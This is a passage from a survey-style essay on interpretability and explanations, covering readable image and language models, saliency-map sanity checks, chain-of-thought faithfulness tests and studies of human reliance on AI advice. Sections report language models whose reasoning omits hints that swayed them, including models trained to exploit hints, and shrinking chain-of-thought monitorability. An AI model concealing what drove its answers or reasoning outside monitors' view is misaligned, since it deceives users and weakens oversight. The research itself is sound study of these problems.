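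The paper also reports an AUC of 0.92 at three years for 183 patients in whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This figure is not comparable with Mirai's 0.72 for all patients. The researchers found the group by analysing results they already had. The 183 belong to a larger group of 549 patients with a steady box, most of whom showed little change between screenings. Five of the 549 (0.9%) developed cancer, compared with 2.6% in the whole collection. A steady box may well identify patients whose scores are more reliable, but this needs to be confirmed in a new set of patients.

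The choice of test patients can affect AUC as much as readability does. An earlier evaluation of Mirai at Emory included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. Removing them lowered Mirai's five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women. At Emory, both models were less accurate for African American patients than for white patients. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. Under 4% of the data used to train the models' shared image network came from African American patients. A hospital whose patients differ from those Mirai was trained on could lose more accuracy by adopting either model without testing it on its own patients than by choosing the more readable AsymMirai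 over Mirai.

*Mammo-FM* (2025) uses a stronger image network, trained on mammograms together with radiologists' reports, in both Mirai and AsymMirai. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) uses AsymMirai's left-right comparison in a larger model that follows a woman over several screenings and gives more weight to a difference that stays in one place. Mirai's lead over AsymMirai in 2024 therefore applies to two particular models with an old image network, and a better network could narrow or widen the gap.

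### Language models with most connections removed

Most work on readable language models also leaves the bulk of the network opaque. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights, the numbers that connect one part of the network to another, to be exactly zero. In their sparsest models, where about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, a neuron takes input from a handful of channels, compared with 2,048 in an ordinary network of the size they mostly used.

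To enforce sparsity, the training program updates all the weights as usual, then sets all but the largest in each matrix to zero after every step. All weights can be nonzero at first, and the program gradually lowers the share that can be over the first half of training, because training would be unlikely to identify the necessary connections if the network had to be sparse from the start.

Measuring readability is harder than measuring accuracy. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network that can reach a loss of 0.15 with every other neuron and channel frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The measure of readability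 is the number of connections in that part, averaged over the tasks, and fewer connections count as more readable.

When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

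Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a model's behavior on untried inputs is better evidence of understanding it than producing a small circuit diagram.

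At any given size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits, which makes them easier to interpret, but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both interpretability and accuracy, because the model has more ways to arrange its connections and each neuron needs fewer of them.

This improvement had not extended beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights when Gao and colleagues wrote, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes that range as the limit. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of equal ability. Chips multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently but save little when the zeros are scattered, and many of the models' neurons stop working during training. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will build a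 frontier model this way. They hope for a readable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

Small circuits may also make people think they understand a model better than they do. In a replication on plain English text, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. It then tested the search program on an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 neurons and channels were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she", so the search can evidently assemble behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

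Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". The program built its circuits from sentences about a man and a woman. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost no probability. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun for the opposite sex from the second person named. The replication's author blames the search program and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

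Evidence that doesn't depend on extracted circuits is more favourable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A related method that takes less compute limits how many neurons are active at once and does not restrict the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that a moderately wider network can make up for the predictive performance lost to extreme activation sparsity.

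### Language models with a concept layer

A concept layer reduces accuracy far less. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs announced a language model with eight billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before the output. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from an unnamed remainder. No existing list of concepts was long enough for general text, so the company used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. It then trained a model to label over a trillion tokens (pieces of words) with these concepts.

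*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the benchmark average of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Some of that gap, perhaps all, could be due to the difference in training compute, so the 10% is a poor estimate of how much the concept layer lowers the score.

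The company's smaller experiments give a better estimate. It trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing, and found a small penalty that stayed the same as the models grew. Larger models were also more readable by the company's own measures. They predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, and less of each prediction passed through the unnamed remainder.

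These results contradict the idea that readability must reduce accuracy more as models become more capable, but they concern only a small part of the network. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the company expects it to hold less than 1% at the size of frontier models. The accuracy penalty is small partly because the constraint applies to so little of the computation. The other 96% of the parameters determine which concepts are active, through steps that nobody can read. If the model rejected the homeowner's application, the concept layer could attribute the word "refuse" to a concept such as "financial risk" but not explain why her letter activated that concept.

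### How the gaps compare with those on tables

For credit files and similar tables, a bank can use a model whose whole computation is readable. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up one curve per input, trailed the best black box by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points in the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues. No image or language model combines full readability with such a small drawback. The bird networks lost a similar number of points, and AsymMirai lost up to 0.05 of AUC, but both still contain an opaque image network. Only the weight-sparse models make the whole computation readable, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

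The same pattern appears in tabular data when a method relies partly on a black box. The local linear method came close to the best black box only when a large network chose the similar cases. Rudin was therefore right to make her claim more cautiously for images than for tabular data.

None of these experiments approaches the scale of the strongest models of late 2026. A fair test at that scale would train an ordinary model and a readable one with the same data, computing and tuning effort. It would compare them on long, difficult tasks as well as on next-word prediction, because a small difference in next-word prediction can hide a large one on those tasks. After training, people who had built neither model would choose the behaviours to be explained and check the explanations by using them to predict what the model does on new inputs.

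Weight-sparse models are too expensive to test at frontier scale. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, a sparse model of equal ability would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. A concept layer is cheap enough to test in a frontier model, though only a company that trains such models could do it. Until one does, any accuracy penalty at that scale has to be estimated by extending the trend in smaller models. Guide Labs tried this for Steerling-8B, and its forecast of the model's loss was off by up to 0.11, equivalent to about 12% in the probability given to each correct token. An error of that size could hide a small penalty.

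## Tests of whether explanations match what the model does

Suppose the bank rates houses with an ordinary image network, and a heatmap of the homeowner's photograph highlights her roof. Neither she nor the bank can check the heatmap against the network's real reasons, because nobody has a readable list of them. Researchers instead test explanations by changing the model or the input in a way whose effect they know in advance. If they destroy what the network has learned, or add a false clue to its input, a faithful explanation must change to match.

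### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network of the same design until it got over 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network had only memorised its training images, so it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a heatmap looks the same for a normally trained network as for either of these, it can't be showing what the normally trained network learned.

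They compared heatmaps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Plain slopes changed as they should when layers were scrambled, and so did GradCAM, which colours coarse regions using the slopes at the network's last image layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they scrambled. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Such a map could trace the homeowner's roof neatly even for a network that had learned nothing about roofs.

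For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. Once the top layers were randomized, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once if the researchers counted whether each pixel's contribution was for or against the class. If they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and people could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several rounds of randomization. With the usual black reference image, black pixels get zero credit whatever the weights are, so the photograph's bright shapes show up in the map, and an analyst who judges it by eye is partly looking at the photograph.

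Later studies also found that some methods respond to scrambling a model's layers and others do not. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still shows the bird's outline after the researchers scramble several blocks of layers, but a modified method removes much of it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the slopes unaltered responds to scrambling.

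*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to an image model designed to be interpretable. The model's maps changed greatly when its weights changed, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test can only expose bad methods. A map of meaningless numbers computed from the weights would also change when the weights did.

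### False cues and radiologists' markings

Planting a cue in the training data allows a more demanding test. The bank could stamp a small blue mark on every training photograph of a house in poor condition. If removing the mark from a new photograph changes the rating, the network relies on the mark, and a faithful heatmap must highlight it.

Similarly, LIME showed Ribeiro and colleagues that their classifier relied on the word "Posting", though nobody had planted that cue. However, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found explanations ineffective at revealing spurious correlations. Much may depend on the type of cue. A stamp in the corner of an image is easy to see on a heatmap, but if photographs of poor houses are slightly blurred because they come from cheaper cameras, the blur covers the whole image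 and the heatmap has no particular area to highlight.

Hospitals can instead compare explanations with radiologists' markings of where a disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. For GradCAM, the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps were better when the model was more confident.

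GradCAM's coarse grid probably causes part of the trouble with small findings. If a nodule fills a quarter of one grid square and the map highlights exactly that square, three quarters of the highlighted area is still outside the nodule.

These results are a good reason not to use heatmaps to locate disease, but they don't measure faithfulness. If a network relies on the word "portable" on the X-ray instead of the lungs, a faithful map highlights the word and scores badly against the radiologist. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score better but hide the network's reliance on the word. Low scores could come from poor maps, from models that rely on the wrong parts of the image, or from both.

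### When methods disagree about one case

Two methods can also explain the same decision differently without either being wrong. For example, if more debt would no longer change an applicant's predicted risk, the slope assigns her debts zero weight because it measures only the effect of the next dollar. Shapley values can still assign them a large share because they measure the effect of the whole difference between her and the comparison case.

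Even a single method can disagree with itself, as Shapley-style shares did when Sudjianto and Burakov switched the comparison group.

Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by scoring the methods. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, one score reveals the parts of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranks highest, a little at a time, and tracks how strongly the network predicts the right class. A good map should raise the prediction early, which makes the area under the resulting curve large. (This area is not the AUC used for predictive accuracy, and 0.5 has no special meaning here.)

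| Order in which parts of the X-ray appear | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.735 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 |
| Random | 0.683 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.639 |
| XRAI | 0.610 |
| GradCAM | 0.594 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.493 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.491 |

Five of the seven methods did worse than a random order. However, several of the lowest-ranked methods did better on a related score and when the researchers inspected their results, and the paper advises caution with the first score. A random order may do well because it scatters pieces over the whole image, which gives the network a rough view of everything, whereas a focused map reveals one patch. The bank therefore can't rely on a published ranking to pick the most faithful heatmap, because the order changes with the score used.

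An explanation can also be unfaithful on purpose, since researchers have shown that people can manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless.

### Hints that language models don't mention

Language models are easy to test with planted cues, because researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to the summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

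Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If it switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model judges whether the chain of thought admits relying on the hint.

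Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought mentioned the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Some of these switches may be coincidences, because an uncertain model can change its answer whenever the wording changes. In those cases there is no influence to mention, so the test understates the model's faithfulness.

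The homeowner would probably see only the final letter, not the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the question asked for a single option, which gave the models little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a bank that keeps only the letter loses most of the evidence about the hint.

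DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% here, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judges used different criteria. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young isolated the effect of the judge by applying several judges to the same 10,276 cases. The table compares two of them. One mostly searches for telltale phrases and passes the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The other uses a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

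| Hint | Admitted, by phrase search and panel | Admitted, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

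The judges differ most on cases involving a professor's opinion. A model might write that the professor prefers C, then argue for C on other grounds as if the opinion had played no part. The phrase search counts this as admitting the opinion's influence, but the stricter judge does not. The choice of judge also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other, so a bank looking for the most candid model would choose a different one depending on the judge.

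### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A short text can't list everything that affected a large network's output. They ran the hint test on three small language models, where it marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting, and then examined the failures in other ways.

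Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The text was therefore doing some of the work. They also separated the two routes by which a hint can act. Suppose somebody adds a note to the homeowner's file that a senior manager favours refusal, and let p be the model's probability of refusing her:

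effect through the text = p(no note, reasoning written with the note) − p(no note, original reasoning)

direct effect = p(note, original reasoning) − p(no note, original reasoning)

If p is 20% with neither change, 45% with only the new reasoning and 40% with only the note, the note raises p by 25 percentage points through the reasoning and 20 points directly. With the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. Results were less uniform in larger models, and in one of them some hints produced reasoning that made the hinted answer less likely.

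This shows that a chain of thought can affect the model's decision, but not that it gives the homeowner the real reason for her refusal. If the manager's note leads the model to write three paragraphs about her debts, and those paragraphs lead it to refuse her, the text has caused the refusal but leaves out the note that prompted it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. Given the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that its explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and an applicant normally gets only one explanation. Extra attempts hardly increased the small models' chance of mentioning the less conspicuous hints.

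Their automatic judge was also weak, missing about two thirds of the chains of thought that mentioned the hint. But the findings held when they repeated the dots test and a related one on texts containing none of the hint's words.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

A chain of thought can explain a decision only if the model needs to write its reasoning down, and that need is shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working, compared with a limit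 of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take almost three years, though the two measurements may not be comparable. Applying a lending policy to one file probably takes less thought than a 40-minute contest problem. A model like Astra might therefore decide the homeowner's case before it writes anything, although being able to decide without written reasoning doesn't prove that it ignores the reasoning it writes.

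In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced part of models' ability to reason without a chain of thought to pretraining, when models learn to predict text. Models that predicted text better at that stage were also better at this kind of reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved it. Later training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning text contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

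If they are right, the model's written reasons become less dependable because the model predicts better. That would be a conflict between accuracy and explainability that comparisons of readable and black-box models don't capture, since it arises without anyone restricting the model to make it readable.

Researchers can search the network's internal numbers for reasons missing from its explanation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words the computation behind each piece of reasoning text, then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect where the text departs from the computation. But the classifier needs examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so any errors in those labels carry over to its results.

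### Faithful to what, and useful to whom

Each of these tests checks one consequence of faithfulness, such as whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are scrambled or whether it mentions a hint, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another. Researchers can compare an explanation with the true reasons directly only when they already know how the model works, and then the explanation is hardly needed. The impossibility theorems show that an explanation that assigns each input a share of the output can satisfy its own definition and still not show how the output would respond to a change in an input.

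A perfectly faithful explanation can still be useless, as a printout of the tree ensemble's 3,000 comparisons would be to the homeowner. Shorter explanations may not help either. Nicolson and colleagues gave ten clinicians a prototype network that estimates the age of a fetus by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with earlier scans. The clinicians were off by an average of 15.7 days when they saw only the model's estimates and 14.3 days when they also saw its explanations. That difference could easily be chance, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations.

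## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

Suppose the bank lets a loan officer overrule its black box. She sees the homeowner's file, the estimated risk of 60%, and a list that attributes 17.5 points of that risk to income and 22.5 to debts. If officers who see all three decide better than officers who see only the file, the bank can't tell whether the list helped, because the estimate alone may account for the improvement.

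To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to compare people who decide alone, people who also see a prediction, and people who see the prediction with its explanation. Suppose officers judge 65% of past applicants correctly on their own, 72% with the prediction, and 73% with the prediction and its explanation. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of eight percentage points, but the explanation contributed only one of them.

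Researchers can assign people to these conditions at random, or take the same people through all of them. Random assignment gives a cleaner comparison but needs many participants, because some officers are better than others. Using the same people throughout removes those differences. But everyone then sees the explanation last, after more practice and another look at the case, so any improvement may have nothing to do with the explanation.

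Experiments on reliance must include some wrong predictions, or participants would do best by agreeing every time. Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is better than one's own judgment and not when it is worse. Most experimenters use a simpler measure, counting how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject right advice (under-reliance). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for studies since 2018 that measured this behaviour objectively and found only 22. They warn against relying on trust questionnaires instead, since a person can trust a system highly and still follow its mistakes. The explanations and other aids in these studies improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

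### The average effect is small

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people chose between categories, such as whether a review was positive or negative. He measured the gain from explanations as a standardised mean difference:

(average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

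The standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's score from the average, and dividing by it puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. If loan officers' scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, a standardised gain of 0.5 is 5 points. Haag also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. The last column of the table converts his results into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations outscores a randomly chosen person without them, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Like the AUC, this chance is 50% when there is no difference between the two groups.

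| People with explained predictions compared with | Standardised gain | Gain if scores vary by 10 points | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 0.52 | 5.2 points | 64% |
| People with the prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 53% |
| People with the prediction alone, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 51% |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) only just excludes zero, and the interval for the better studies includes zero.

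Haag judged each study's risk of bias on factors such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whom they dropped from the analysis. The gain from adding explanations to the prediction was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies where he had some concerns, and 0.28 in the four high-risk studies. The gain over no help did not shrink in the low-risk studies, where it was 0.62. Weak methods seem to have inflated estimates of the value of explanations but not of predictions.

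A gain of 0.09 is almost impossible to detect in a single experiment. To have an 80% chance of finding it, a researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group, whereas Haag's 68 comparisons with the prediction alone had around 113 people each in both groups together. Experiments of that size will produce contradictory headlines by chance even if the true effect is always the same. Haag concludes that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the task. His own numbers support this only weakly, because removing five unusual comparisons eliminated most of the variation beyond chance and left the average gain at 0.10. (Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so this doesn't rule out real differences between tasks either.)

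The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain over the prediction alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Most of the explanations were post-hoc, so the result provides little evidence about models that are readable by design.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) sets a harder test by comparing people working with AI against the better of the people alone and the AI alone. In the invented example, officers with the explained estimate score 73%, eight points above officers alone. If the model alone scores 76%, officers with the estimate still score three points below it.

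Their meta-analysis covered 74 studies, and on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They report that combinations tended to beat both partners when the people were better than the AI to begin with and to fall short when the AI was better, and that explanations didn't change this pattern.

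The two meta-analyses are compatible, since a model's predictions can greatly improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. If the bank's model already outperforms its officer, keeping her in the decision is hard to justify on accuracy alone, even if she is given explanations. The bank may have other reasons to keep her, such as needing someone to answer for the decision.

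### Agreement, overload and the cost of checking

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, gave people an AI about as accurate as they were, which left plenty of room for each to correct the other. The tasks were judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from the US law-school admission test (LSAT). People did better with the AI than without it, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

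How such a change affects accuracy depends on the model. For a yes-or-no decision like a loan,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of predictions that are right, a is how often people follow the right ones and b is how often they follow the wrong ones. If an explanation raises both a and b by 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 6 points when the model is right 80% of the time, by 2 points when it is right 60% of the time, and not at all at 50%. The officers are no better at telling good advice from bad, and the bank could have had the same gain by telling them to follow the model more often.

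*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing how a whole model works helps people catch its mistakes. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with predictions from models that behaved identically. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the formula. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect information overload, since people busy following the arithmetic may not check whether the answer is sensible.

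This experiment is more relevant to Rudin's position than most of those in Haag's analysis, because it tests a readable model rather than a post-hoc explanation. It is evidence against assuming that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes in individual cases, but it doesn't refute Rudin's claim that readable models help experts find errors in data over months of work.

Other experiments have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they might gain. In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI helped people find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.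 Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

By this account, "your debts equal a full year's income" is a useful explanation for a loan officer because she can check it against the file in seconds and then decide whether it justifies a refusal. She can't check "Debts contributed 22.5 points" without running the model herself, and even a correct number doesn't show that the model is right about this applicant.

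Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied explanations in a setting where people could easily check a language model's verdicts. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled each claim true or false and gave its degree of certainty, and two source documents were one click away. One group also got written reasons for the verdict, another got written reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

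Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the kind of explanation made no reliable difference. But explanations did change how people checked the evidence. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received reasons. People apparently used the explanations as a substitute for the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, but it would be risky where the written reasons misrepresent the documents. Warren and colleagues argue that people judged the model well because they had the evidence, but their experiment can't establish this, because every participant had access to the documents.

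An explanation can also help by making people less sure of themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German real estate agents were asked to price four apartments. For each one, they could estimate the price themselves or leave it to an AI without seeing its answer. Before starting, a random half studied graphs of how the AI's price depended on each fact about an apartment. A price counted as correct if it was within 10% of the actual listing price.

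| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their own prices agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Share of apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error over all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The difference in how many prices the agents got right could be due to chance, and further analysis found no sign that they had learned to price better. They had become less overconfident and more willing to hand over to the AI apartments they would have priced badly. In a second experiment, 200 people who work in finance and insurance assessed peer-to-peer loans. Explanations raised the share they handed over from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the share of correct decisions from 63.2% to 66%. Their confidence changed mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

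These are among the clearest gains from explanations in professional work. But the agents with explanations still did worse than the AI would have done on its own, with an average error of €113,524. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades agents to delegate more work to it will tend to help, and a plain statement of its accuracy might have helped as much as the explanations did. The experimenters deliberately withheld that information, so their results can't show whether it would have.

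### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write explanations that anyone can read, which removes one obstacle to checking. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first tested such explanations on picture puzzles in which people infer a missing panel from the pattern of the others. Twenty-seven participants answered each puzzle alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

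| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People answered more accurately after seeing the prediction, but they weren't more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by about a fifth of a point and didn't improve their answers. These figures combine puzzles explained in words with puzzles explained by a heatmap, so they don't describe language-model explanations alone. The rise in confidence is small but unhelpful. People who were more confident before seeing the AI's answer were also less likely to switch to it when it differed from their own.

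A follow-up with separate groups of 20 people gave a similar result. People alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with the AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no reliable difference between those shown a bare prediction, a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities for each option. People who read written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but the groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. The groups also received predictions from different AI models, which makes them harder to compare.

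On LSAT questions, written explanations did much better. Cohen and colleagues again assigned 20 people to each group and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten:

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
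| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

As explanations are supposed to help them do, people followed more of the AI's right answers and caught more of its wrong ones, and they scored 72.5% to the AI's 60%. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory offers a plausible reason. Readers can find flaws in a written argument by comparing it with the passage in the question, but they can't easily do this with a pattern of shapes. However, the 24-point gain is far larger than the average in Haag's analysis and comes from 40 people in the two groups, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone designs a system around it. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

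A larger experiment, using records more like a bank's, found no improvement in people's decisions when they were given explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how 320 people predicted either whether somebody's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. The AI predictions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and were right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some people saw only the AI prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

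None of the explanation styles measurably changed accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of that increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. That last finding comes from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't make them follow the AI more often than the neutral ones did. Participants may have noticed that the wording was overdone.

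GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards. The researchers generated new explanations with more recent models and judged them similar enough not to expect very different results, but they didn't test the new explanations on people. A newer model would probably predict better and write more convincingly. Better predictions would make people's extra agreement with the model less harmful, but more convincing writing could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

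### Clinicians

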